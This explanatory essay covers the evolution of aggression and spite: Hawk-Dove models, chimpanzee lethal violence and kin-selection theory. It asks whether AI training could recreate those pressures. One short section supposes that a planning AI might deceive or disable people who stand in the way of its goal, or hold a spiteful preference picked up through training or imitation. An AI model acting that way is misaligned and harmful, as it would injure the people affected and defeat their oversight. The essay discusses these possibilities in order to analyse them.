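# Why Spite and Aggression Evolved, and Whether Training AI Recreates Those Pressures

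## What aggression, spite, punishment and dominance mean

Animals fight over food, mates and territory. People do too, and they also punish, take revenge and occasionally harm someone even when doing so also hurts them. Evolutionary biologists explain much of this by arguing that, under certain conditions, natural selection favored individuals that harmed others because they or their relatives left more descendants. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has no such ancestry. Engineers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers inside it until its output scores well on some measure. If natural selection produced hostility in animals, would a trained machine have any?

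"Hostility" can refer to an effect or a wish. Biologists define spite by its effect on reproduction, while in everyday speech the word means a wish to harm. Either can occur without the other.

The broadest term is *aggression*: behaviour that harms or threatens another individual, whatever the motive and whoever benefits. Researchers who study people often add a condition about intent. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a review of attempts to reduce aggression, counts only acts with a clear intent to harm, so as to exclude accidents and surgery. That works for humans, who can usually report what they meant. It works badly for wasps and computer programs, where the existence of any intent is the very thing in dispute, so it is better to settle first whether an act did harm and to ask about motive afterwards. (A successful operation drops out anyway,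 since the patient ends up better off.)

Motives for human aggression fall roughly into two groups, reactive and proactive, though many acts mix the two. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a review of aggression in children and adolescents, describes reactive aggression as an angry or defensive response to provocation, frustration or threat, with high bodily arousal. It describes proactive aggression as deliberate, goal-directed and calm.

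### Four kinds of social act

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social behaviour by how it affects the *fitness* of the individual that acts and of the recipient. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. Each individual can gain or lose fitness, which gives four classes of behaviour. *War and peace* (Leggett, Brown and Reece, 2014), a review of social behaviour in parasites, gives an animal example of each.

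| Class | Actor | Recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit | gains | gains | Naked mole-rats that live as a group run less risk of predation, cold and starvation |
| Selfishness | gains | loses | A male lion that takes over a pride kills his predecessor's cubs, which brings the lionesses into season sooner |
| Altruism | loses | gains | Worker ants and bees forage, guard and raise young while a queen does the breeding |
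| Spite | loses | loses | Sterile soldiers of the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* kill unrelated embryos inside the same host |

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) states two conventions for classifying an act. First, costs and benefits are counted over a whole lifetime, so a bird that is wounded while driving off a rival but then keeps the nest site for years has gained. Second, fitness depends on the actor's own number of surviving offspring, not on how that number compares with its neighbours'. If an animal gives up one offspring to make its neighbour lose three, the act is spite, because the animal's own fitness has fallen even though it now does better than the neighbour. The act becomes selfish if the two families compete for the same few places, because the loss of the neighbour's young leaves room for more of the actor's own to survive. Biologists call this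 *local competition*, and it is the main reason selfishness and spite are hard to tell apart.

*Selfish harm* is harm that raises the actor's own lifetime fitness or, for a machine, its reward. *Evolutionary spite* is harm that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the victim. Confirmed cases of evolutionary spite are very rare, partly because an observer can seldom rule out that the actor will benefit later. The wasp soldier is a good candidate because it never reproduces, so it can't gain offspring later. Its siblings get the food that the dead embryos would have eaten. Hamilton's rule is a formula for how large the gain to relatives must be for such a trait to spread.

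### Why a trait spread, and what the individual wants

Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells out of their nests, and the ethologist Niko Tinbergen gave two explanations for this. The *proximate* explanation, or mechanism, is that a gull tends to remove objects that are light, have frilly edges and are white or the colour of an egg. The *ultimate* explanation, or survival value, is that herring gulls and other aerial predators have more trouble finding nests without shells. Both are true, and the gull doesn't need to know anything about predators for the second to hold.

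West and colleagues apply the same distinction to human punishment. When people punish someone who has failed to cooperate, activity rises in the dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in reward, so at the proximate level people punish because it satisfies them. Why human brains came to work that way is a separate question, and the answer must be some past advantage in fitness. People also get this satisfaction when the advantage is missing, as in laboratory games where they pay to punish strangers they will never meet again.

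A *spiteful preference*, which psychologists also call psychological spite, belongs on the proximate side. It means wanting another's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) uses nearly this definition for machines and includes vengefulness, the wish to hurt those who seem to have done wrong. The spiteful party need not end up worse off. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) notes that psychological spite harms both sides in the short term but may still raise the actor's fitness in the long run. Someone who ruins a rival out of hatred and then gains the rival's customers has a spiteful preference and has committed selfish harm. Conversely, the wasp soldier's behavior is evolutionary spite whether or not the wasp wants anything.

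### Punishment and dominance

*Punishment* is harm that responds to an act and changes how the target or onlookers behave later. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, set out a stricter definition from the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker. One individual cheats another, the victim accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then cooperates more, so that the victim gains overall. Reef fish may do this to the smaller cleaner fish that pick parasites off them. Cleaners prefer to eat the reef fish's protective mucus, and punishment may push them back to the parasites. Because the punisher benefits over its lifetime, this kind of punishment counts as selfish harm in Hamilton's scheme.

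Watson and colleagues distinguish punishment from spite by motive. A punisher harms another individual to achieve some further goal, while a spiteful individual wants the harm itself. They illustrate the difference with two experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more than they did, regardless of how it got the food. The capuchin result is weaker evidence of spite than it looks, because an animal that dislikes unequal shares would do the same without wanting its partner to suffer.

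People's motives for punishing are just as hard to infer. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games designed to distinguish between possible motives. The most common strategy was never to punish. Those who did punish seemed to be trying to equalize payoffs more than to change anyone's behavior.

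*Dominance* is priority of access to resources that others concede because of past or threatened fights. The idea goes back to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who published his account of the "pecking order" in hens in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) builds on a definition in which one member of a pair consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. The yielding is essential, so an animal that eats first only because it arrived first is not dominant. Earlier researchers often used access to food or mates as a proxy for dominance, then found that aggression, mating and feeding were often only weakly correlated. Once a pair has settled which one yields, the two can resolve later conflicts without fighting, so a stable hierarchy may involve little fighting even though it depends on the threat of it.

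### Three hard cases

A bird may defend more land than it needs. Defending the surplus takes effort and shuts others out, and in the late 1970s some biologists called such territories spiteful. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, classify them as selfish, because the owner's offspring face less competition for space. D. B. Krupp has argued for counting only the primary effects of an act, which would make the large territory spiteful again. Counting the total effect seems better, because it separates harm that benefits the actor from harm that benefits only the actor's relatives, and the two evolve under different conditions.

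Rejections in the ultimatum game are harder to classify. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything, so a player who rejects $2 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Both lose money, but the evolutionary classification depends on lifetime fitness, and a reputation for refusing bad offers might bring the player better ones later. The rejection alone doesn't reveal the motive either. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* attributes some rejections to a wish to enforce fairness and others to pleasure in the proposer's loss.

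A chess program trained on a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss raises its reward by wrecking its opponent's position, so within the game this is selfish harm. Chess cannot show whether the program also has a spiteful preference. One side's gain always equals the other side's loss, so a program that valued only its own score would choose the same moves as one that valued only its opponent's defeat. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a game in which both players can win, or in which hurting the opponent lowers the program's own score.

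### What natural selection requires

Natural selection requires that individuals differ (*variation*), that offspring resemble their parents in those differences (*heredity*), and that the differences cause some individuals to leave more offspring than others (*differential reproduction*). For example, a population might start with 1% aggressive individuals, with every offspring copying its parent's type and aggressive individuals leaving 1.1 offspring for each one that a peaceful individual leaves. The ratio of aggressive to peaceful individuals then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and after about 48 generations half the population is aggressive. If offspring did not resemble their parents, the extra offspring of aggressive individuals would not make aggression more common in the next generation.

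The three conditions don't require genes or flesh, so computer programs could meet them if they varied, passed on their traits and spread at different rates. A *selection pressure*, in the wider sense that also covers training, is a process's systematic tendency to keep variants with a given trait.

### How a language model is made

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program reduces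 the error by *gradient descent*, which means it calculates how the error would change with each parameter and moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for the step size. Over trillions of words, the network becomes good at continuing almost any human text, including quarrels, threats and revenge stories.

Such a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In fine-tuning, developers run the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, often conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces its own answers or carries out tasks. It receives a score from human raters, from another model that predicts human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then makes high-scoring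 behaviour more likely.

Nobody writes a goal into the network at any of these stages. The score acts somewhat like fitness. It shapes what the model does, but the model need not represent or pursue it, just as the gull need not think about predators. Unlike evolution, ordinary training has no population of rivals and no offspring, only one set of parameters that changes step by step.

### Where hostility in a machine could come from

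One possible source of hostility in AI, and the one most like evolution, is direct selection for it. If training rewards an agent for finishing ahead of others, or if people most often copy systems that damage their competitors, harmful tendencies can raise a system's score or its chance of being copied, and so persist.

Imitation does not require such a reward. A model trained to continue human text learns how angry, jealous and vengeful people write and act, and it may reproduce their behaviour without the history that produced it in people. Macé and colleagues list selection and imitation as possible origins of a spiteful preference in AI. They add that a small tendency from either could grow in situations unlike those in the system's training.

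Harm can also be a calculated means to something else. A system with an ordinary goal and some ability to plan might deceive or disable whoever stands in the way, much as the chess program takes a rook, without wanting the victim to lose anything. Such a system would switch to an easier route to its goal that hurt nobody, while a system with a spiteful preference might still choose the harmful one.

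## Fighting over food, mates and rank

Animals of the same species mostly fight over things that only one of them can have, such as a carcass, a nest site or a chance to mate. Winning such a fight is selfish harm, because the winner gains what the loser goes without. It is harder to explain why animals seldom fight as fiercely as they could. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. A snake that did bite its rivals would win more mates and leave more young, whatever happened to the species. This undermines the explanation biologists accepted for a long time, that restraint evolved because too many injuries would endanger the species.

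Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked instead for an advantage to the individual. Their central idea was the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, roughly a way of behaving that no rare alternative can beat once nearly all animals in a population have adopted it. E(J, I) is the payoff to an animal playing J against one playing I. Strategy I is stable if E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I) for every other strategy J. If the two payoffs are equal for some J, strategy I must do better against J than J does against itself, or J could slowly spread by chance.

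### The Hawk-Dove game

The simplest model of this kind is the Hawk-Dove game. People often credit it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the paper simulated five strategies that were more complicated.

Two animals want a prize worth V, counted in extra offspring. A hawk attacks and keeps going until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove displays but runs away if the other attacks. Two hawks have equal chances, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get half each on average. With V = 4 and C = 10 the payoffs are these:

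| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk | −3 | 4 |
| A dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither type can take over the whole population. A rare hawk among doves gets 4, while the doves get 2 against each other. A rare dove among hawks gets 0, which is better than the −3 that hawks get against each other.

If a proportion p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, a hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, and a dove averages 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 0.4. At 30% hawks, hawks average 1.9 and doves 1.4, so hawks increase. At 50%, hawks average 0.5 and doves 1.0, so hawks decline. The same calculation with V and C in place of the numbers gives p = V/C. The balance can consist of 40% of animals always attacking, or of every animal attacking in 40% of its contests.

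At this equilibrium only 16% of contests are between two hawks, so most end without a fight. But everyone averages 1.2, less than the 2 they would average if all were doves. A population of doves can't last, because any hawk that appears in it does better than the doves.

If V exceeds C, the whole population becomes hawks. With V = 12 and C = 10, a hawk averages 1 against a hawk and 12 against a dove, while a dove averages 0 against a hawk and 6 against a dove. Attacking is therefore better against either opponent, even though a population of hawks averages 1 and a population of doves would average 6.

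Maynard Smith and Price found something similar in their simulations. They awarded 60 points for winning and deducted 100 for a serious injury. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing one. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while an animal that fled at the first dangerous move averaged +19.5 against hawks, because it escaped unhurt and wasted little time. Hawks therefore could not take over, and the most stable strategy was to fight by the conventions and hit back only when attacked. Raising the chance of injury to 90% reversed the result, because whoever struck first usually won. Deducting as many points for retreat as for injury also reversed it.

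Maynard Smith and Price also analysed contests in which neither side can injure the other and the more persistent animal wins. Each animal sets a limit on how much fitness it will lose by persisting. Both lose fitness at the same rate until the one with the lower limit quits, and the other takes a prize that adds v to its fitness. No fixed limit is stable, since a mutant willing to hold out slightly longer would beat it. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random, with probability density (1/v)e^(−x/v) for a limit of x. If v = 4, the average limit is 4 and about 14% of contestants choose a limit above 8. The lower of two such limits averages 2, so each animal loses 2 on average for an even chance of gaining 4, and their combined loss equals the value of the prize.

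### When animals fight to the death

Some animals routinely kill their rivals. A honeybee colony can have only one queen, and newly emerged queens fight until one is left, even though they are probably relatives. Male fig wasps that hatch in the same fig fight dangerously over the females there. Their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge.

Leimar and McNamara explain such cases by the loser's remaining chances to reproduce. A young stag that backs down can try again next autumn, but a honeybee queen that backs down will probably never reproduce. She loses almost nothing more by dying, so injury matters little compared with winning. Leimar and McNamara consider these remaining chances more important than the threat of retaliation, which the 1973 paper emphasized. The animals' weapons fit this explanation. Horns and antlers have tended to evolve from short, dangerous spikes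 into large structures suited to display and pushing, while the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of fig wasps have stayed efficient at killing.

### Sizing up a rival

In the hawk-dove model, the contestants are equally strong and know nothing about each other, which is rarely true of real animals. In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker argued that the harmless opening of a contest lets each side judge who would win a serious fight. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has given way. Serious fights should be most common between animals too evenly matched for the early stages to show which would win. Funnel-web spiders vibrate the web they are fighting over, which reveals their weight, and the lighter one leaves. A likely loser can win if researchers glue a small lead weight to its back.

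A version of the Hawk-Dove game shows how much it matters for animals to assess their opponents' strength. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* gives the chance q that A beats B as 1/(1 + e^(−(x_A − x_B)/a)), where x is fighting ability and a small value of a means that the stronger animal nearly always wins. If the winner of a fight gains V and the loser loses C, an animal that fights back against an opponent certain to fight expects qV − (1 − q)C. With V = 4 and C = 10, this is 14q − 10, which is positive only if q exceeds 71%. An animal should therefore give way to a determined opponent unless it is clearly more likely to win.

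Bluffing complicates this. A small stag can't roar like a large one, so a roar is fairly good evidence of size. But any animal can act as though it badly wants the prize, so early theorists concluded that natural selection would make such signals worthless. The biologist Magnus Enquist disagreed, because a bluffer may provoke an opponent that is willing to fight. More motivated birds do tend to use stronger threats, but no model yet explains the long sequences of different threats that many birds exchange.

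### Ownership and rank

Evenly matched rivals could settle a contest by convention, for example by letting whoever arrived first keep the prize. If every animal attacks as the owner and gives way as the intruder, and is equally often each, it averages 2 and nobody is injured. A hawk in this population gets 4 as an owner but averages −3 as an intruder, because the owners fight back, so it averages 0.5 overall. A dove averages 1, so neither can invade. The opposite convention, in which owners always give way, is equally stable in this model.

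Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners generally win contests over territory because they are stronger or value the place more. Respect for ownership as such is possible in theory but probably explains little of what animals do. The speckled wood butterfly once seemed a perfect example of such respect. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In one experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to settle there and then released the first. The new owner won every time. But in later fieldwork, owners that had left for a while usually won their patch back after an aerial contest. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near the patch persisted longer.

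The Hawk-Dove payoffs show how much two animals can gain by settling which of them is dominant. Suppose two equally matched animals compete for 100 prizes, again with V = 4 and C = 10. If they fight every time, each finishes at −300 on average. If they fight once and the loser yields from then on, the winner finishes at 400 and the loser at −10, so even the loser does far better than by fighting every time.

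The same arithmetic explains why hierarchies sometimes break down. High rank brings many prizes, so a subordinate may have good reason to challenge even if it has only a modest chance of permanently overturning the order. Most fighting should occur when ranks are forming or in doubt. In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to beat a stranger, and one that has just lost is more likely to lose again. Animals can also learn by watching others fight. One that has lost to B and then sees A beat B could yield to A without a contest. Recent models reproduce some of these effects by letting each animal adjust its readiness to fight based on the outcomes of earlier fights.

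### Why males often fight harder

Sexual selection is selection through competition for mates. A female mammal can raise only so many young, however many males she mates with, but a male can have more offspring with each additional mate. A male that keeps rivals away may father many young while his rivals father none. In the Hawk-Dove game, V is therefore larger for males, so they fight more. Females also fight when V is large, as honeybee queens do.

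In chimpanzees, gorillas and savanna baboons, the top male typically wins his position by defeating other males one at a time. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, expects such males to have higher fitness than other males. Emily Wroblewski and colleagues tested this in 2009 for the chimpanzees of Gombe in Tanzania by identifying the fathers of 34 young born over 22 years. Higher-ranking males generally fathered more young, but low-ranking males fathered more than they would have if access to females strictly followed rank. Some avoided fights by leading a female away from the group and mating in private, and some by fathering young with less sought-after females. Among bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, the top male usually owes his position to his mother's support.

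### Killing among chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees also kill each other. Some researchers think killing is an evolved tactic for removing rivals. Others blame people, who have cleared forest, hunted chimpanzees and, at some research sites, fed them, which drew crowds. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities to compare the two explanations. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees: 58 observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected. They found one suspected killing by bonobos.

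Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred cases, the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. In attacks between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. Unlike two hawks fighting each other, eight animals attacking one run little risk, so C is small and even a modest prize can justify an attack.

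The team then tested which features of a community predicted its number of killings. The data supported the best statistical model, which used the number of adult males and the population density, 6.8 times more strongly than the model based on human disturbance. The community with the highest rate, Ngogo in Uganda, lived in a fairly undisturbed forest and had never received food from people. There were no killings at Bossou, the site people had altered most. The evidence for the two predictors is less robust than the evidence against human disturbance. Only density remained a clear predictor when the team excluded Ngogo, and only the number of males did when it added suspected killings.

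The anthropologist Brian Ferguson disputed the study in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. Researchers writing for ProSocial World also disputed it, arguing that poaching, crop raiding and habitat loss have shaped chimpanzee behaviour differently in each place. A single disturbance score might well miss these local histories. Density can't be the whole explanation either, since killing at Taï in Ivory Coast was rare even when the population there was larger and denser, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*.

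These correlations don't establish that killing benefits the killers, because more males and more crowding could produce more deaths even if killers gained nothing. Testing for a benefit requires counting offspring. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* counted them at Ngogo, where the chimpanzees had killed many neighbours and taken over land. Afterwards the females had more young, and more of the infants survived, probably because of better feeding and perhaps because fewer hostile neighbours were left to kill infants. This is the most direct evidence so far that killing can benefit the killers, though it comes from one community before and after one expansion. It also doesn't explain why a male would join an attack when he could stay behind and share the new territory. The odds of eight to one may be part of the answer, since they make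 joining low-risk.

An even stranger case has since emerged at Ngogo, where the community began to polarize in 2015 and had split in two by 2018. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) records 24 attacks by one side over the next seven years, which killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) puts the western group, which did the attacking, at 83 chimpanzees and the central group at 107. The victims were former companions, so chimpanzees don't have to grow up apart to become enemies. Science Media Centre Spain noted that a similar split at Gombe in the 1970s was open to the objection that people had been feeding those chimpanzees, which doesn't apply at Ngogo.

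### How violent a mammal is the human?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans but differ greatly in how often they kill, so neither is a reliable guide to human ancestors. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) used a much wider comparison, gathering causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculating the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. The average was about 0.3%. Related species tended to have similar shares, so the team used humans' place in the family tree to estimate a human figure of 2%, nearly seven times the mammal average. Primates as a group are fairly violent, and killing is more common in species that are social and territorial, as humans are.

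The team compared this estimate with records from more than 600 human populations. The rate in prehistoric bands and tribes was close to 2%. Violence was higher in most later periods, then dropped sharply in the modern age. In state societies, it was lower than the estimate. Human genes can't have changed enough in a few centuries to explain that drop, so institutions and circumstances must matter a great deal, whatever people inherited.

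The 2% figure doesn't measure an instinct for murder or war. For other mammals, it includes deaths from infanticide, cannibalism, maternal abandonment and accidental injury, while for humans it covers only intentional killing. *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016), a critical commentary, argues that aggression is not one trait that can be traced through a family tree, and that the fossil and archaeological data on humans are very different from the data on other animals. In Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson admired the scale of the work but expected people to wrongly take it as proof that war goes back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

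Later research supports the objection that aggression is more than one trait. *Origins of violence* compared primate species and found that different kinds of killing tended to evolve together, but that species with frequent mild aggression were no more likely to kill. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* found no overall difference in aggression between the two species in captivity, but wide differences between groups of the same species.

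### Hot and cold aggression in people

Wrangham argues that humans have unusually little reactive, or hot-tempered, aggression and a great deal of proactive, or planned, aggression. Strangers on a crowded train usually don't fight, but people also organize executions, ambushes and wars.

Wrangham's explanation is that language and planning allowed weaker men to combine against a bully. *Honor in the Wild* summarizes his idea that self-control helped people hold back their own tempers and cooperate to expel or kill those who didn't. Over many generations, men who lost their tempers easily would have left fewer descendants, much as farmers breed tamer animals by removing the fierce ones. The killings were themselves proactive aggression. Wrangham points to signs of domestication in human remains from the last 300,000 years, but bones can't show who killed whom, and other pressures towards tolerance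 could have left similar traces.

The distinction fits the Hawk-Dove game well. In a face-to-face quarrel, both sides may get hurt, so C is high. When several animals plan an attack on one, C is lower for the attackers, and they can wait until it is low. An animal could therefore become calmer in everyday life and still be very dangerous when it had the advantage.

Much human killing is nevertheless hot-tempered, and young men commit a large share of it. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson studied homicides committed in Detroit in 1972 and found that young, unmarried and unemployed men were heavily overrepresented among both killers and victims. Many of the killings grew out of disputes over insults or status that looked trivial to outsiders. Daly and Wilson argued that the men were competing for status among other men. In the past, a man known to back down might have lost resources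 and marriage prospects, and a young man with few of either had less to lose by taking a risk.

They treated a homicide as evidence of how strong a conflict had been, and did not claim that killing usually benefits the killer. In their view, the death was often an escalation that went too far. The pattern is consistent with sexual selection, but unemployment and being single also tend to go with poverty and nights spent among other young men, which could raise the risk for other reasons. Evolution may explain why status matters so much to young men, but the number who die over it depends heavily on the society they live in.

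### Is war an adaptation?

Humans also fight in organized groups, as in war. Some anthropologists think natural selection has favoured a human tendency to join lethal raids on other groups. Others consider war a fairly recent product of settled life, population pressure and political hierarchy. Much of the argument is about mobile foragers, whose way of life is the closest available model of how people lived for most of human history.

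Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events in 21 mobile forager societies and classed most of them as homicides, with a few feuds and a minority of wars. They took this as evidence against the economist Samuel Bowles's work on war's role in human evolution. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that he had never claimed war was prevalent among such foragers, and had instead asked whether ancestral warfare affected the evolution of human social behaviour. It could have done so without being the most common form of killing, if wars caused heavy enough losses when they occurred.

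The science writer John Horgan made a similar point in Scientific American's *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, arguing that killings between chimpanzee communities are too rare to support the claim that war has deep roots. Wilson and colleagues found 62 such killings in 426 years of observation, summed across communities, or about one every seven years per community. Killings at that rate are rare from day to day but add up over a chimpanzee's lifetime, and they matter more if a few deaths can win a territory.

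The comparison with chimpanzees has a different weakness. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates, but that nobody knows whether they inherited this behavior from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. In *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, Dunn (2026) reports that John Mitani, who has studied the Ngogo chimpanzees since 1995, does not share the common view that their split parallels human conflict.

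Selection probably favoured several abilities used in war, such as forming coalitions, distinguishing insiders from outsiders and attacking when the risk is low. It has not been proven that selection also favoured war itself. People use the same abilities to hunt, trade and make alliances, and peaceful dealings between groups also appear to be old.

### What the models depend on

All of these explanations apply only when rivals want the same scarce thing. If food is plentiful, one more meal is worth little, so V is low. With V = 1 and C = 10, the share of hawks falls from 40% to 10%.

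In this model, animals hold back from fighting because they can be injured. As C shrinks towards zero, V exceeds it however small the prize, and the whole population becomes hawks, because an animal that could fight without risk would never have a reason to give way.

Finally, winning has to lead to more offspring. If hawks won every carcass but raised no more young than doves, their share of the next generation would stay the same.

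## Harming others at a cost to oneself: kin selection and local competition

The Hawk-Dove game can explain aggression that wins the aggressor a resource, such as a carcass. It can't explain why a sterile wasp soldier kills, since the soldier gains no offspring by killing. A gene that makes its bearers lower their own fitness to hurt others seems certain to die out. W. D. Hamilton took up this puzzle in 1970, using the same rule he had used to explain altruism.

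The rule counts copies of a gene, whichever body they are in. A gene can spread by helping its own bearer to reproduce or by helping other individuals that carry it. Biologists call the second route *kin selection*, since the other carriers are usually relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a social act if

−C + RB > 0

where C is the number of offspring the actor loses, B is the number the recipient gains, and R is their relatedness. Full siblings usually have a relatedness of 0.5. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more therefore passes the test, because −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5.

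In a spiteful act, both the actor and the recipient lose offspring, so C is positive and B is negative. If R is zero or positive, the left side of the rule is always below zero, so selection can favour spite only if R is negative.

That seemed impossible at first, because biologists usually read R as the probability that two individuals inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, and a probability can't be negative. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, recounts that Hamilton accepted negative values after discussions with George Price, who later wrote the 1973 paper on animal conflict with Maynard Smith. In Hamilton's rule, R is measured relative to the population average, so it is negative when the recipient is less likely than average to carry the gene. Suppose 30 of 100 animals carry a gene, and the carriers kill ten others, only one of which is a carrier.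 The gene's share rises from 30% to 32% (29 of 90 survivors) because the victims carried it less often than the population as a whole.

### Deriving negative relatedness

Patel and colleagues derive R from competition for a fixed number of places in the next generation. If some individuals leave fewer surviving offspring, others must leave more. An act of harm then affects three parties: the actor, the victims, and the bystanders who face less competition afterwards. Let B1 be the change in the victims' fitness and B2 the change in the bystanders'. The three changes add up to zero:

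−C + B1 + B2 = 0

Q1 is the probability that the actor shares a gene with a random victim, and Q2 is the same probability for a random bystander. The gene for harming spreads if the gains and losses, weighted by these probabilities, come to more than zero:

−C + B1Q1 + B2Q2 > 0

The first equation gives B2 = C − B1. Putting that into the second and dividing by 1 − Q2 gives

−C + B1(Q1 − Q2)/(1 − Q2) > 0

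This is Hamilton's rule, where the actor's relatedness to the victims is R = (Q1 − Q2)/(1 − Q2). R is negative exactly when the victims are less similar to the actor than the bystanders are.

Suppose the victims are unrelated to the actor (Q1 = 0), the bystanders are its siblings (Q2 = 0.5), and the act makes the actor lose 1 place and the victims lose 3. Then R = −0.5/0.5 = −1, and the rule gives −1 + (−1)(−3) = 2, so selection favours the act. Counting places leads to the same conclusion. The siblings take all 4 places that the actor and victims lose. Because the siblings share half the actor's genes, those places count as 2 for the gene, more than the 1 the actor lost.

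If the actor can't tell siblings from strangers, it harms both equally often. Then Q1 = Q2, R is zero, and only the cost is left. Selection can therefore favour spite only if the harm falls mainly on less similar individuals. Biologists call the ability to treat individuals differently according to kinship *kin discrimination*.

### Harming anyone within reach

Several theorists nevertheless concluded that indiscriminate spite could evolve in very small populations. They started from the fact that an individual's average relatedness to its whole population, including itself, is zero. In a population of N, the actor is related to itself by 1 and to each of the other N − 1 members by R. For the average to be zero, 1 + (N − 1)R must be zero, so R = −1/(N − 1). R is negative because the actor is included in the average, which leaves everyone else slightly less similar to the actor than average.

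If harming another individual lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and the victim's by 10, Hamilton's rule with this R becomes −1 + 10/(N − 1) > 0. Selection therefore favours the harm only in groups of fewer than 11. Hamilton thought populations that small were usually on the way to extinction, and he described spite as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

Patel and colleagues accept the arithmetic but call the behaviour selfish. In this example, the actor and its victims together lose 11 places. The whole group, including the actor, then competes for those places, and the actor wins an average of 11/N places.

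| Group size | Places the actor wins back | Actor's net result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.52 | −0.48 |

The actor ends up with more surviving offspring in exactly those groups where selection favours the harm. Hamilton, Alan Grafen, and Rory Smead and Patrick Forber had all counted the actor among those who benefit from reduced competition. As a result, only the initial cost appeared as an effect on the actor, while the places it won back appeared as a benefit to kin. Both methods correctly predict whether the trait spreads, but only Patel's shows whether the actor itself gained offspring overall.

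The same correction applies to the oversized bird territories that some biologists had called spiteful. In Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker's 1979 model, taking more land lowers the owner's fertility, takes resources from its neighbours and leaves fewer young to compete for space in the next generation. Patel and colleagues reanalysed a version with several local groups and found the same best territory size, 1/(aN), where a is the fertility lost for each extra unit of land and N is the total population. With a = 0.05, the best size is 2 units in a population of 10 and 0.2 in a population of 100. Neighbours in this model are never less similar to the owner than birds elsewhere, so R is never negative and the extra land can't be spite.

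In this model, the best territory size is the same however far young birds disperse. When they settle near home, an owner's neighbours are often relatives, which favours restraint. But those relatives' offspring also compete with the owner's offspring for the same places, and the two effects cancel exactly.

### How local the competition is

A chick that starves in one valley makes no room for chicks in the next valley if birds never move between them. Spite therefore depends on the size of the group that competes for the same places, which may be tiny even when the species numbers millions. Gardner developed this point in a chapter that he and Stuart West published as *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004). *Spite and the scale of competition* defines the *scale of competition*, *a*, as the proportion of an individual's competitors that belong to its own social group. At *a* = 1 everyone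 competes only with group members, and at *a* = 0 with the whole population.

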